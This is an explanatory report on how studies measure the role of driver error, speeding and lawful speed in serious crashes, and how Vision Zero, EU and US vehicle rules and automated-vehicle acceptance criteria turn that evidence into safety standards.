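The other half of the study measured the speeds of drivers who had not crashed. According to *Speed, Crash Risk and Injury Severity* (Fitzharris, Corben and colleagues, 2022), a team returned to crash sites on the same day of the week, within 30 minutes of the time of the crash, and measured the speed of passing traffic with a laser speed camera. The team recorded 1,942 vehicles at 102 sites where a car had left its lane, and took the same measurements at junctions where cars on crossing paths had collided.

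The researchers needed each driver's age and sex to compare risks, so they sent questionnaires to the nine drivers who had passed closest to the time of each crash. A third replied. The final analysis covered 247 drivers in 146 crashes and 1,039 control drivers. It compared each crashed driver only with people who had driven through the same place in the same direction and made the same manoeuvre. Solomon's 1964 study did not match drivers in this way.

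The study's main limit is that it includes only crashes that put at least one driver in hospital. It leaves out drivers who misjudge a gap at 30 km/h and dent a door, and drivers who make the same mistake at 100 km/h without anyone being hurt. The study can therefore show what severe crashes have in common, but not how often a given mistake leads to one. It also recruited no pedestrians or cyclists, and it excludes crashes that killed the driver at the scene, unless another driver went to hospital.

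### Driver error and risky roads

Driver error contributed to 59.5% of the crashes, far below 94%, probably in part because MUARC seems to count several other human failings separately. Fitzharris and colleagues found that distraction contributed to 48.8% of crashes, drowsiness to 24.5%, alcohol or illegal drugs to 19.8% and sudden illness to 10.0%. In 20.3% of crashes a driver looked but failed to see the danger, and in 20.5% a driver disobeyed a signal or give-way sign.

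MUARC also examined whether the road had made error more likely. It classed a site's design as risky if the speed limit was 80 km/h or more and the site had at least one listed flaw, such as a hidden dip, narrow lanes without a proper shoulder, misleading line markings or a poorly marked junction. About 22% of the sites met this definition. Error contributed to 72.4% of the crashes there and 55.6% of the crashes elsewhere.

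Bad roads may well produce more errors, but this comparison is weaker evidence for that than it looks. In town, most crashes caused by misjudged gaps damage only the vehicles, so few of them appear in a sample of hospital patients. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the same misjudgement can put someone in intensive care. Errors could therefore make up a larger share of severe crashes on fast roads even if drivers made no more of them there. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count errors among the drivers who passed safely, but the laser camera measured only their speed.

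### How much speeding adds to the risk

Exceeding the limit contributed to 26.2% of all the crashes and to 36.6% of those with MAIS3+ injuries.

Using the control drivers, Fitzharris and colleagues estimated that the risk of a hospital crash rose by 7.6% with each km/h of speed. This compounds to 44% at 5 km/h over the limit, 109% at 10 km/h and 201% at 15 km/h. Drivers 5 km/h below the limit had 31% less risk than those at the limit. The researchers also tested more complicated curves, but none fit the data better, so they found no sign that slower drivers were at extra risk.

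These figures combine the chance of crashing with the chance that a crash puts the driver in hospital. For example, drivers aged 76 or over had about seven times the risk of those aged 40 to 59, and part of that difference must come from frailty.

The same researchers estimate that full compliance with speed limits would prevent only 7.9% of hospital crashes. Speeding was not much more common among the drivers who crashed (18.6%) than among the control drivers (15.2%), and most of those who sped were less than 5 km/h over the limit.

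The estimate leaves out 21 crashes in which a driver was over the alcohol limit or had taken illegal drugs. Excluding them makes sense for isolating the effect of speed, because 13 of those 21 drivers were speeding, compared with about one in five of the others. But it also removes some of the most harmful speeding, since someone had a MAIS3+ injury in 18 of the 21 crashes.

Fitzharris and colleagues warn that 7.9% is probably too high because it assumes that speed was the only contributing factor in the crashes that compliance would prevent. This worry seems misplaced, since removing one necessary cause is enough to prevent a crash.

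Hauer makes a more serious objection to the Adelaide case-control study. People who speed may take other risks too, and the model adjusted only for age and sex. The questionnaire may also have biased the results. If careful drivers were more likely to reply, the control group was slower than real traffic, and the study overstates the danger of speeding.

### Lawful speeds that cars cannot protect against

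A driver can obey the limit and still crash too fast for the car to prevent serious injury. To find out how often this happened, MUARC set the highest impact speed at which the car should have protected its occupants in each crash, based on the car's safety rating, the type of crash and what the car hit. The actual impact speed was higher in 70% of crashes.

Speeding made such impacts more likely. They occurred in 86.4% of crashes with a speeding driver and in 64.1% of crashes in which the drivers kept to the limit. But most of these impacts occurred in the second group, because those crashes were much more common. The table applies these percentages to 100 crashes, 26.2% of which involve a speeding driver.

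| | Impact within the car's protection | Impact beyond the car's protection |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers within the limit | 26 | 47 |
| At least one driver speeding | 4 | 23 |

So nobody had been speeding in about two-thirds of the impacts that were too fast for the car. An automated vehicle that always kept to the limit would still travel at the speeds that led to those 47 crashes. To do better, it would have to avoid the collision, brake earlier or drive below the limit.

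Better cars reduce the problem, but 41.7% of drivers in cars with the top five-star safety rating still crashed at a speed beyond their car's protection. The share of drivers who exceeded their car's protection also varied by crash type. It was 78.9% in crashes where a vehicle left its lane, which include head-on collisions and impacts with trees, 62.4% where vehicles crossed paths, and 57.4% in rear-end crashes.

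MUARC's maximum speeds are only a rough guide to who gets hurt. Impacts exceeded those speeds in 81.5% of crashes with MAIS3+ injuries, but also in roughly half of those with only minor or moderate injuries. The 70% figure would be far too high for crashes in general, because slow impacts seldom put anyone in hospital.

The driver, the car and the road all met MUARC's safety criteria in only 2% of the crashes, or about eight. The road criteria included a speed limit low enough for the kinds of crash that could happen there. The driver criteria covered seat belts, speeding, alcohol, drugs, phone use and severe drowsiness, so a driver could meet them all and still misjudge a gap. No driver in these crashes had a MAIS3+ injury, but about four would have at the sample's average rate. Eight crashes are too few to prove much, but they fit the idea that an error need not cause a serious injury if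 the speed suits the road and the car.

Speed limits strongly influence how fast people drive. At the sites where cars had left their lanes, the median speed was at or slightly below the limit on nearly every kind of road, and only 15% of drivers exceeded the limit by 3 km/h or more. Compliance was worst in 70 km/h zones, where 38% exceeded the limit by that much. Since most drivers already travel at or near the limit, stricter enforcement can do little about impacts at lawful speeds.

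### What slower impacts would prevent

MUARC estimates that if impact speeds had been 10 km/h lower, 12.3% fewer of the hospitalised drivers would have had MAIS3+ injuries. This is a surprisingly small drop, given that in the US impact-speed curves from 2020, a 10 km/h reduction cuts the odds of serious injury by about 40% in frontal impacts that are not head-on and by 70% in side impacts.

Most of the gap probably comes from the sample. Fitzharris and colleagues fitted their curve only to people in hospital, so it gives the probability that a hospitalised driver has a MAIS3+ injury. The calculation assumes that everyone who went to hospital after the actual crash would also have gone after a slower one. But some would have had only bruises and not needed hospital, and some crashes would not have happened. The true benefit of slower impacts is therefore likely well above 12.3%.

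The researchers also simulated ten of the crashes again with speed limits 10 to 30 km/h lower and every driver obeying them. In six of the 24 simulations, the vehicles avoided each other or stayed on the road. Half of the ten crashes were avoidable under at least one lower limit. In one collision on a road with a 100 km/h limit, lowering the limit to 90 or 80 km/h reduced the damage to the cars, and with a 70 km/h limit, braking prevented the collision.

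Lowering the speed limit slightly was mostly not enough to reduce the impact to a level the cars could protect their occupants from, especially where the original limit was 90 or 100 km/h. The ten selected crashes show that a lower limit can prevent a crash even when the driver makes the same mistake, but they can't show how often it would work.

### The Adelaide estimate

Doecke, Elsegood and Ponte (2021), in *The contribution of various levels of speeding*, estimate that speeding accounts for 18% of fatal and serious road trauma. They used data from event data recorders in 283 striking vehicles, 74 of which had been speeding, and weighted the cases to reduce sample bias.

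Their method is counterfactual, meaning that it compares what happened with what would have happened if no one had been speeding. For each speeding vehicle, a model estimated how much lower the impact speed would have been if the driver had started from the speed limit. Injury risk curves then converted the actual and hypothetical impact speeds into probabilities of death or serious injury. For vehicles that were not speeding, the two probabilities are the same. Adding them up over all the vehicles gives

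share due to speeding = 1 − (sum of probabilities at the limit ÷ sum of probabilities at the actual speeds)

Suppose three drivers crash while keeping to the limit, each with a 5% risk of a death or serious injury. A fourth crashes while speeding, with a 10% risk that would have been 5.5% at the limit. The risks add up to 25% at the actual speeds and 20.5% at the limit, so speeding accounts for 4.5 ÷ 25, or 18%, of the total risk. These numbers are invented, but the share of drivers who are speeding is close to the study's.

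This method doesn't require an investigator to judge whether speeding contributed to a particular crash, but any errors in the braking model or the risk curves will also affect its results. Because it estimates the effect of speeding through impact speed, it may also miss crashes that a slower driver would have avoided in other ways, such as by keeping control in a bend.

### Why the shares for speeding differ

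The four percentages for speeding look contradictory until they are set beside what each one counts.

| Share | What it counts | Crashes or injuries covered |
|---|---|---|
| 26.2% | Crashes to which speeding contributed | All crashes in the Monash study |
| 36.6% | Crashes to which speeding contributed | Monash crashes with MAIS3+ injuries |
| 7.9% | Crashes that full compliance would prevent | Monash hospital crashes without alcohol or illegal drugs |
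| 18% | Trauma that full compliance would prevent | Deaths and serious injuries in the Adelaide study |

The second share is higher because speeding makes impacts harder, so it is more common in severe crashes. Recorder data show the same pattern. In a sample of crashed cars from an auction yard, the Centre for Automotive Safety Research in Adelaide found that 26.4% of striking vehicles had been speeding. *Speeding in Victorian high-severity crashes* (Elsegood and Doecke, 2025) reports a share of 53% in fatal crashes in Victoria.

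The drop from 26.2% to 7.9% happens in two steps. First, the 7.9% estimate excludes crashes involving alcohol or drugs and counts drivers instead of crashes, and only 18.6% of the remaining drivers were speeding. Second, by the formula for the attributable fraction, only about four in ten of the speeding drivers' crashes would not have happened without the extra speed.

If the same four in ten applied to the crashes with MAIS3+ injuries, the 36.6% share would fall to about 16%, close to the Adelaide estimate of 18%. This is only a rough check, because the two studies used different samples and methods, but it suggests that 7.9% and 18% differ mainly because the first covers all hospital crashes without drink or drugs, while the second covers only the worst outcomes. The 18% figure is more relevant to a target based on serious injury, but it still means that more than four-fifths of the deaths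 and serious injuries would remain if everyone obeyed the limit.

### "System failure" and "extreme behaviour"

Another group of studies sorts crashes by whether the people involved were broadly following the rules. In *The relative contribution of system failures and extreme behaviour*, Wundersitz and Baldock (2011) distinguished extreme behaviour, meaning deliberate, dangerous risk-taking, from system failure, meaning crashes in which compliant road users made an error.

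One study attributed 57% of 83 fatal crashes in South Australia to system failure. Extreme behaviour played a part in only 3% of 272 non-fatal injury crashes in the city and 9% of 181 in the country. A follow-up by Wundersitz, Baldock and Raftery (2014) found that fatal crashes attributed to system failure were more likely than those involving extreme behaviour to happen by day, on weekdays and on rural roads with high speed limits.

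The latest study in the series, *System Failures and Extreme Behaviour in Fatal and Injury Crashes* (Wundersitz and Raftery, 2025), attributes an even larger share of crashes to system failure: 70% of 157 fatal crashes and 93% of 235 injury crashes. Wundersitz and Raftery suggest that extreme behaviour has become less common in fatal crashes partly because fewer of them involve alcohol.

The name "system failure" is misleading, since these crashes usually begin with a road user's error. A driver might misjudge a gap, pull out of a side road and be struck by a vehicle travelling at a lawful 80 km/h. The US survey would assign the critical reason to the driver, who made the last mistake. The South Australian researchers would record a system failure, because they believe roads, cars and speed limits should allow for such mistakes. The 94% and the 93% could therefore describe the same crashes.

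Everyone involved had obeyed the law in almost half of the fatal crashes and 72% of the injury crashes, so roughly a fifth of each sample counted as system failures even though someone had broken the law. *Serious injury crashes* (Mackie, Gulliver and colleagues, 2017) reports that the first South Australian study treated speeding as extreme only if the driver was more than 50% over the limit. The threshold for alcohol was 0.15 g per 100 ml of blood, three times the usual Australian limit. A sober driver travelling at 80 km/h in a 60 km/h zone would have met neither threshold, but would have been about 16 times as likely to crash as one travelling at 60, according to the fitted Adelaide risk curve.

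Mackie and colleagues set a lower threshold in New Zealand. They classed behaviour as reckless if a driver was more than 20 km/h over the limit or if two less serious factors, such as smaller amounts of speeding, occurred together. They found reckless behaviour in 47% of 100 fatal crashes and 30% of 200 serious-injury crashes involving cars and other light vehicles. The 30% is more than four times the share attributed to extreme behaviour in the latest South Australian injury crashes. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the lower threshold.

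The New Zealand researchers also recorded whether the road user, the vehicle, the road and the speed environment had each contributed to a crash, so one crash could have several kinds of failure. Road users contributed to 99% of the fatal crashes and 93% of the serious ones. *Contributing Factors to Fatal Crashes* (Wrightson, Mackie and colleagues, 2026) applied a revised version of the method to 200 fatal crashes from 2024 and found more than one kind of failure in 99% of them and all four kinds in 56%.

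Low thresholds help explain these very high figures. In the 2017 study, any car aged 14 years or more counted as a vehicle failure, when the average car in New Zealand was 14.2 years old. Age probably does matter, because in fatal collisions between vehicles the victims' cars were 16 years old on average and the other cars about 10. But without a control group like the one in Victoria, the researchers could not measure how much more common most of these failures were in crashes than in ordinary traffic.

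The comparison of fatal and serious-injury crashes is more informative, since both groups were coded in the same way. Nearly all crashes in both groups involved failings by road users, so the presence of failings alone cannot explain why only some crashes were fatal. The surroundings differed much more. The speed limit was 100 km/h in 76% of the fatal crashes and 54% of the serious ones, and cars hit a roadside object in 55% of the fatal crashes and 31% of the serious ones. Extreme speed contributed too, as drivers were more than 20 km/h over the limit in 20% of the fatal crashes and 7% of the serious ones.

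Reckless driving and ordinary mistakes also tend to produce different crashes. Wrightson and colleagues found reckless behaviour in more than half of the fatal crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road. Head-on collisions between heavy and light vehicles mostly involved mistakes by middle-aged, fully licensed drivers on fast roads without a centre barrier. In most of the fatal crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, no illegal behaviour contributed to the death, and the most common factor was distraction or inattention.

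Wundersitz and Baldock concluded that improving the road system would reduce crashes much more than concentrating on extreme behaviour. This may be right, but their classification cannot establish it, because it counts how many people were following the rules and doesn't measure how many crashes a barrier or a lower speed limit would prevent. A barrier can also save a drunk driver, and enforcement can prevent some of the illegal driving that they counted as system failure.

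### Error, unlawful speed and lawful speed

The evidence is strongest for unlawful speed. The Monash and Adelaide teams used different methods, and both found that ending speeding would prevent a worthwhile minority of severe crashes or injuries.

Error is far more common than speed in these crashes, but the studies don't show how many serious injuries eliminating it would prevent. Estimating that would require knowing how often drivers make the same errors without crashing. Error looks less important in the South Australian and New Zealand studies mainly because they classify it under another name or record other failures alongside it.

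Among the impacts that exceeded the car's protection, about twice as many involved lawful speed as involved speeding. The number of injuries that lower lawful speeds would prevent is less certain, because MUARC relied only on a curve fitted to hospital patients and ten simulated crashes. The before-and-after studies of speed limits are better evidence of this, and they found fewer casualties even though drivers kept making mistakes.

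## How road and vehicle safety standards use the evidence

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed a road safety bill based on Vision Zero, the long-term goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads. *Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) explains the design rule that follows from this goal: no foreseeable crash should be more violent than a person can withstand without long-term loss of health. The rule largely excludes vehicle damage and injuries that heal.

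The rule allows for the mistakes people will keep making. Road users must still obey the law, but if they don't, or if injuries happen anyway, the designers must change the system. They can lower speeds, separate traffic or improve cars. They don't have to reduce the number of crashes. Tingvall and Haworth point out that a safe junction might have more crashes than a less safe one, as long as none causes lasting harm.

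They proposed a maximum travel speed for each kind of road:

- 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians
- 50 km/h at junctions where one car can hit another in the side
- 70 km/h where cars can meet head-on
- 100 km/h or more where neither a side impact nor a head-on collision is possible

These speeds assume that everyone wears a seat belt, keeps to the limit and drives a car of the best current design. *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* (Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, 2023) adds that the 1999 values treat travel speed and impact speed as the same, so they do not account for braking before impact. They also do not explicitly allow for the frailty of older people. No data existed at the time to test the values, and later attempts failed because speed records were incomplete and car models differed too much.

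The four speeds are not equally strict when judged by newer injury risk curves. Estimates put a pedestrian's risk of serious injury at 10% at speeds close to the 30 km/h limit. In the curves Doecke and colleagues published in 2020, the risk is about 1% for a side impact at 50 km/h but about 36% for a head-on collision between cars each travelling at 70 km/h. The head-on risk is too high for a policy that aims for zero serious injuries, unless the cars brake before impact.

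### Speed limits for a 2030 car

Rizzi and colleagues, a group of seven experts that included Tingvall, tried to update these values for a time when every motor vehicle on the road dates from 2030 or later, which they expect in Sweden by about 2050. They discussed each type of crash until they agreed on the figures. They drew on published injury studies but did not fit the limits to crash data.

For most crash types, they started with the highest impact speed that people should survive without serious injury and added the speed that automatic braking should remove before contact:

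**maximum travel speed = tolerable impact speed + speed lost in braking**

They considered a head-on collision between two cars tolerable at up to 60 km/h each and expected braking to remove 20 km/h before impact, which gives a limit of 80 km/h. When a car hits a lorry head-on, the car takes nearly all of the change in velocity because the lorry is so much heavier. The closing speed must then stay within 60 km/h, or 30 km/h each, so the limit falls to 50 km/h with the same braking. For cyclists, a tolerable closing speed of 20 km/h plus 20 km/h of braking gives a limit of 40 km/h.

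At junctions, the group accepted a delta-v of 40 km/h for a car struck in the side. If a 3,500 kg car travelling at 60 km/h hits a 1,500 kg car, the momentum formula gives the lighter car a delta-v of 42 km/h, so a speed limit of 60 km/h roughly fits. But the group conceded that even today's best cars cannot protect people at that delta-v, so the limit depends on improvements that carmakers have yet to make.

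For pedestrians, the tolerable impact speed is zero, because even a slow impact can cause a serious fall. The limit therefore depends on how early the car detects a person. The group assumed about half a second between detection and full braking. It allowed 40 km/h where the sensors can establish that nobody could reach the car's path within one to two seconds, and 5 to 7 km/h where parked cars block the view.

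A car travelling at 40 km/h, with a half-second response and braking at 7 m/s², needs 14.4 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.3 seconds at that speed. It can therefore stop for a pedestrian who appears two seconds ahead, but it hits one who appears one second ahead at about 24 km/h. The risk of serious injury is then about 8% by the Waymo researchers' formula, so one second, the lower end of the range, does not meet the group's own standard.

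The proposal also assumes that a car cannot outrun its sensors. Its software would prevent it from going faster than the speed from which it can stop within the distance it covers in three seconds, and the driver could not override this. With the half-second response, the condition is

0.5 × v + v² ÷ (2 × a) ≤ 3 × v, so v ≤ 5 × a

The maximum speed is 126 km/h on a dry road with braking at 7 m/s², 90 km/h on a wet road with braking at 5 m/s², and 36 km/h on ice with braking at 2 m/s². The rule would hardly affect a driver on a dry, open road but would slow cars a great deal on slippery ones. To apply it, a car must measure the road's grip as it drives, and researchers are still working on ways to do this.

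### How much risk to tolerate

Every threshold includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. The Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, found in its review *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025) that most researchers call a speed safe if no more than 10% of collisions at that speed cause a death or a MAIS3+ injury. Waymo's TARGET thresholds use the same figure. The World Bank has used 1%, and Rizzi and colleagues chose zero for pedestrians.

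The main reason for choosing a 10% risk is that estimates of the speed for a 1% risk are statistically unreliable. This justifies reporting the 10% point, but it does not make one serious injury in ten collisions acceptable. The foundation acknowledges that deaths and serious injuries would still occur at its recommended speeds.

The choice of accepted risk can change a speed limit more than most improvements to a car can. On Doecke's curves, lowering the accepted risk from 10% to 1% reduces the speed for head-on crashes from 53 to 28 km/h. For pedestrians, the Waymo researchers' formula gives no speed for 1%, because its estimated risk is above 1% even at zero speed. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so a zero-risk rule has to prevent contact, as the Swedish group's rule for pedestrians does.

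The safe speed also depends on how injury is defined. For rear-end crashes, Rizzi and colleagues set the limit at a 10% risk of long-term neck symptoms, which occurs at a delta-v of only about 15 km/h. They therefore wanted closing speeds between cars of equal weight to stay below 30 km/h, although rear-end crashes at that speed seldom cause MAIS3+ injuries.

A limit on risk per collision also doesn't account for how often collisions happen. A junction with 20 collisions a year and a 10% risk of serious injury in each averages two serious-injury crashes a year. A junction with 200 collisions a year and a 1% risk has the same average, but only this one would meet a 1% limit.

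The table compares three sets of recommended speeds, in km/h. The Road Safety Foundation gives its speeds in miles per hour.

| Where the road allows | Tingvall and Haworth | Rizzi and colleagues | Road Safety Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars to hit pedestrians | 30 | 40 with a clear view, otherwise 5–7 | 32, or 16 near schools and hospitals |
| Side impacts between cars | 50 | 60 | 48 |
| Side impacts with lorries | no figure | 40 | 32 |
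| Head-on collisions between cars | 70 | 80 | 48 |
| Head-on collisions with lorries | no figure | 50 | 32 |
| Neither side nor head-on collisions | 100+ | 100+ with roadside barriers | no figure |

Much of the gap between the British figure of 48 km/h and the Swedish figure of 80 km/h for head-on collisions arises because the British figure is for cars already on the road, while the Swedish one assumes stronger cars with automatic braking. The foundation also points out that a safe speed has to protect the people in the lighter car, whose delta-v can be up to 20% higher than in a collision between cars of equal mass.

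Official documents don't always use the best evidence. According to *Road Safety Priorities for the EU in 2026* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council, the European Commission's February 2026 review of its road safety policy gave a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h a 20% chance of survival. This is the old, biased estimate. A 30 km/h limit is still justified, but the risk of serious injury is the better argument for it.

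ETSC wants the Commission to recommend 30 km/h on urban streets where people walk or cycle among motor traffic, 70 km/h on undivided rural roads and at most 120 km/h on motorways. For the first time, the Commission has promised guidance on managing speed.

### The objection from travel time

Planners have traditionally set speed limits by weighing travel time against crashes. Suppose 10,000 vehicles a day use a 10 km stretch of undivided road, and the authority lowers the limit from 80 to 50 km/h. Each trip takes 4.5 minutes longer, which adds up to 750 hours a day, or about 270,000 a year. If the change prevented one serious injury a year, an economist might object that accepting the same delay elsewhere could prevent more injuries.

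Tingvall and Haworth reject this kind of calculation on principle, quoting an ethical rule that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". They also make the practical point that a society can have higher speeds if it pays for safer roads. In this example, a barrier between the two directions of traffic would remove the risk of head-on collisions and allow 80 km/h or more.

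*Vision zero: How it all started*, a later paper on the policy's origins, replies that professionals who provide roads have no right to trade users' lives and health for benefits to society. It also argues that authorities have used the habit of blaming road users as an excuse for leaving dangerous roads unchanged.

Rizzi and colleagues also argue that higher speeds are unfair to pedestrians, who pose very little danger to anyone else yet suffer the injuries while drivers save the time. This argument is persuasive for city streets, where a 30 km/h limit also hardly affects travel times. It is weaker for rural roads, where most of the people at risk are the drivers who benefit from the higher speed.

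Vision Zero still involves weighing costs and benefits. No country can put barriers on every road at once, and Tingvall and Haworth suggest using traffic volume as a guide to where changes matter most. Accepting a 10% risk in each collision also trades some safety for speed. The principle's main practical effect is to make road authorities justify speeds at which people could not survive a crash unharmed.

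### Vehicle rules that limit speed

The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 includes measures to limit speed and to prevent collisions, both of which can reduce serious injuries. Its main speed measure is *intelligent speed assistance*, which uses cameras and satellite maps to find the local speed limit and warns the driver or slows the car if it exceeds that limit. According to Driving Vision News, the requirement took effect in July 2022 for new models and July 2024 for all new cars.

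Jost (2022) cites research suggesting that the technology could eventually cut road deaths by 20%. That is plausible if nearly all drivers comply, since the Adelaide researchers attributed 18% of deaths and serious injuries to speeding. But EU law lets drivers override the system, so the effect will probably be smaller.

Intelligent speed assist also has to identify the speed limit correctly. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026), a trade magazine article, reports tests of three cars on British roads by Thatcham Research, an insurers' research centre. The worst car showed the right limit over 91.3% of the distance driven, but at only 74.3% of the places where the limit changed. The best car scored 98.4% and 90.3% respectively.

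EU approval tests measure accuracy by distance, which can hide errors at the moments when a driver most needs the information. If the limit changes every kilometre and a car takes 50 metres to update its display, the displayed limit is correct for 95% of the distance but wrong just after every sign. The cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 and 100 mph. Thatcham warned that such errors lead drivers to switch the system off, though Awan gives no figure for how many do.

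Nobody has yet established how many injuries the EU requirement prevents. ETSC (2026) reports that the Commission will evaluate the whole regulation in 2027.

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended a national requirement in 2023, according to Streetsblog USA's *Three Ways America Could Import Europe's New Speed Limiter Law* (2024). Some states, including Virginia and Washington State, have passed narrower laws under which drivers with records of extreme or repeated speeding may have to use a speed limiter. These laws target people with a very high individual risk but miss the far more numerous drivers slightly over the limit, who accounted for most of the potential benefit in the Adelaide re-analysis.

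Companies can go further with their own vehicles. Many have long used governors that stop a lorry or van from exceeding a fixed maximum such as 65 mph (105 km/h), but these do not slow it on a city street. IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026) describes active speed assistance, which prevents the driver from accelerating past the local limit, sometimes with a margin. *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, the study behind it, covers 13 fleets, and those with active systems reported less speeding and fewer violations. Most also reported other benefits, such as less hard braking. The study relies on the fleets' own accounts rather than a controlled trial, and it does not estimate injuries prevented.

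The EU may also weaken an existing speed rule. Vans and lorries above 3.5 tonnes must have a limiter set to 90 km/h. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt electric vans of up to 4.2 tonnes, because the weight of their batteries puts many of them over the threshold. ETSC objects that a heavy van is just as dangerous to others whatever powers it, and the momentum formula supports this because it depends only on mass and velocity.

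### Vehicle rules that prevent collisions

Automatic emergency braking, which detects a vehicle or person ahead and brakes if the driver does not, became common in the United States through a voluntary pledge. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of their cars, SUVs, pickups and vans. They have met the last target, for the heaviest of these vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

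The pledge required only modest braking. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph (16 km/h) in a test at either 12 or 25 mph (19 or 40 km/h), or by at least 5 mph (8 km/h) in both tests. A car that braked from 40 to 24 km/h before hitting the car in front could pass. Many current systems perform much better.

The federal standard, FMVSS 127, is far stricter. NHTSA adopted it in May 2024 and revised part of it that November after petitions (NHTSA, 2024, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*). It requires new light vehicles to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also respond to vehicles at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) and to pedestrians at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking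 Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA projected that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

Large carmakers were to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to give them until September 2031, and small manufacturers until September 2032. The delay is not yet final, although NHTSA's announcement is titled *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published.

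NHTSA says automatic braking has improved less than it expected. In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency is also asking for evidence on false alarms, since a car that brakes for no reason could cause a crash. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and pointed out that the government is also speeding up the introduction of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

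Nearly all new American cars already have some form of emergency braking, so the delay mainly affects how well these systems work. This matters because a system that prevents minor collisions at 25 km/h but fails at 90 km/h will reduce the number of crashes much more than the number of serious injuries.

The best measured effect is that of early braking systems. Rizzi and colleagues cite studies in which these systems reduced a car's risk of hitting the vehicle in front by 38%. Rear-end crashes are among the least likely to cause serious injury at a given speed, so the share of all serious injuries prevented must be much smaller than 38%.

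Lane keeping addresses more dangerous crashes. The EU requires emergency lane-keeping systems, which steer a drifting car back, on the same timetable as speed assistance. In one study that Rizzi and colleagues cite, cars drifting into oncoming traffic accounted for 11% of crashes with at least moderate injuries. The share with driver assistance was 6%, but this was a prediction rather than a measured effect. Drivers can override the systems, which also need visible road markings that snow can hide. Barriers work more reliably, and flexible ones along the roadside cut serious injuries from cars leaving fast rural roads by about 90%.

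New rules also take years to reach most of the cars on the road. In July 2026 the EU added a warning for distracted drivers and further requirements to protect pedestrians. ETSC cites the European Court of Auditors' finding that the EU's vehicle safety regulation will prevent fewer deaths than expected because Europeans are keeping their cars longer. Importers can also register large American pickups through individual approvals, which exempt them from the regulation, although high, blunt fronts are especially dangerous to pedestrians.

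Small electric cars could be another exception. The Commission has proposed freezing new safety requirements for them for ten years to keep costs down. ETSC objects that these cars will mostly drive in cities, among pedestrians and cyclists. On 4 November 2026, committees of the European Parliament backed a wider package that would create a new category for these cars and add safety requirements for cars and vans. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026).

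### What crash-test speeds mean for protection

In a collision, a car's structure, seat belts and airbags protect the people inside. Carmakers design these to perform well in standard tests, so the test speeds largely determine how much protection a car offers.

Consumer testers drive cars into a full-width rigid barrier at 50 to 56 km/h. In another common test, part of the car's front hits a deformable barrier at 64 km/h. Rizzi and colleagues describe this second test as equivalent to a head-on collision in which both cars travel at 50 km/h, because the barrier absorbs some of the energy. Euro NCAP, Europe's crash-test programme, also tests a sideways impact with a pole at about 30 km/h. A car that slides into a tree at 60 km/h has four times as much kinetic energy as it would in the pole test.

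Protection falls off quickly above the test speed. Rizzi and colleagues cite crash tests by IIHS in which the estimated risk of an injury of AIS 3 or higher was 15% at 64 km/h, 59% at 80 and 78% at 90. The car has only 56% more energy to absorb at 80 km/h than at 64, but the risk is almost four times as high. Once the front has crumpled as far as it can, the passenger compartment begins to deform.

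A good rating also gives little information about some common crashes. A barrier test roughly simulates hitting a car of the same weight, so it does not show what happens when a small five-star car hits a large SUV. Age also matters, because at a delta-v of 48 km/h, men over 55 have 2.5 times the risk of serious injury of younger men, according to research that Rizzi and colleagues cite. Collisions with moose bypass the car's protection almost entirely. The delta-v is only 8 to 15 km/h, often too low to set off the airbags, but the animal's body can come through the windscreen.

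Many undivided roads have speed limits well above the speeds these tests represent. Two cars that collide head-on at a legal 80 km/h each, without braking, have 2.6 times the kinetic energy of two cars at 50 km/h. This helps explain why 70% of the impacts in the Monash study exceeded the car's protection, even though nobody was speeding in most of those impacts.

The Swedish group's 80 km/h limit would require cars to withstand a head-on collision with each travelling at 60 km/h, assuming the brakes remove 20 km/h before impact. If the relation between barrier and head-on speeds stays the same, that corresponds to a barrier test at about 77 km/h, close to the speed at which the IIHS tests gave a 59% risk. Doecke's curve, based on real crashes, gives a lower risk of about 18% at 60 km/h, which is still well above the usual 10%. If the brakes removed only 10 km/h, the risk on that curve would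 double.

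## How acceptable risk is defined for automated vehicles

The rules for ordinary cars cover brakes, structures and warnings, and leave the driving to a licensed person. An automated vehicle has no such person, so someone must decide how well the software has to drive before it may carry passengers. The four main kinds of acceptance criterion require the vehicle to be safer than the average driver, match a careful and competent one, stay below a fixed rate of harm, or be free of "unreasonable risk". Most rules combine two or more of these, and few specify whether they concern crashes, deaths or serious injuries.

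### Why crash counts mislead

Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance in a city, and 2% of those crashes seriously injure one person. Two automated vehicles cover the same distance on the same streets.

| | Crashes | Serious-injury risk per crash | Expected serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |
| Vehicle A | 50 | 4% | 2.0 |
| Vehicle B | 80 | 1% | 0.8 |

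Vehicle A has half as many crashes as human drivers but injures just as many people. It might avoid most minor collisions but cross junctions at full speed. Vehicle B has 60% more crashes than A, perhaps because it brakes early and other cars run into it at low speed, but it causes 60% fewer serious injuries. A regulator who ranked the two by number of crashes would wrongly license A before B.

Crash counts are still useful as an early warning, because crashes are far more common than serious injuries and so a difference shows up sooner.

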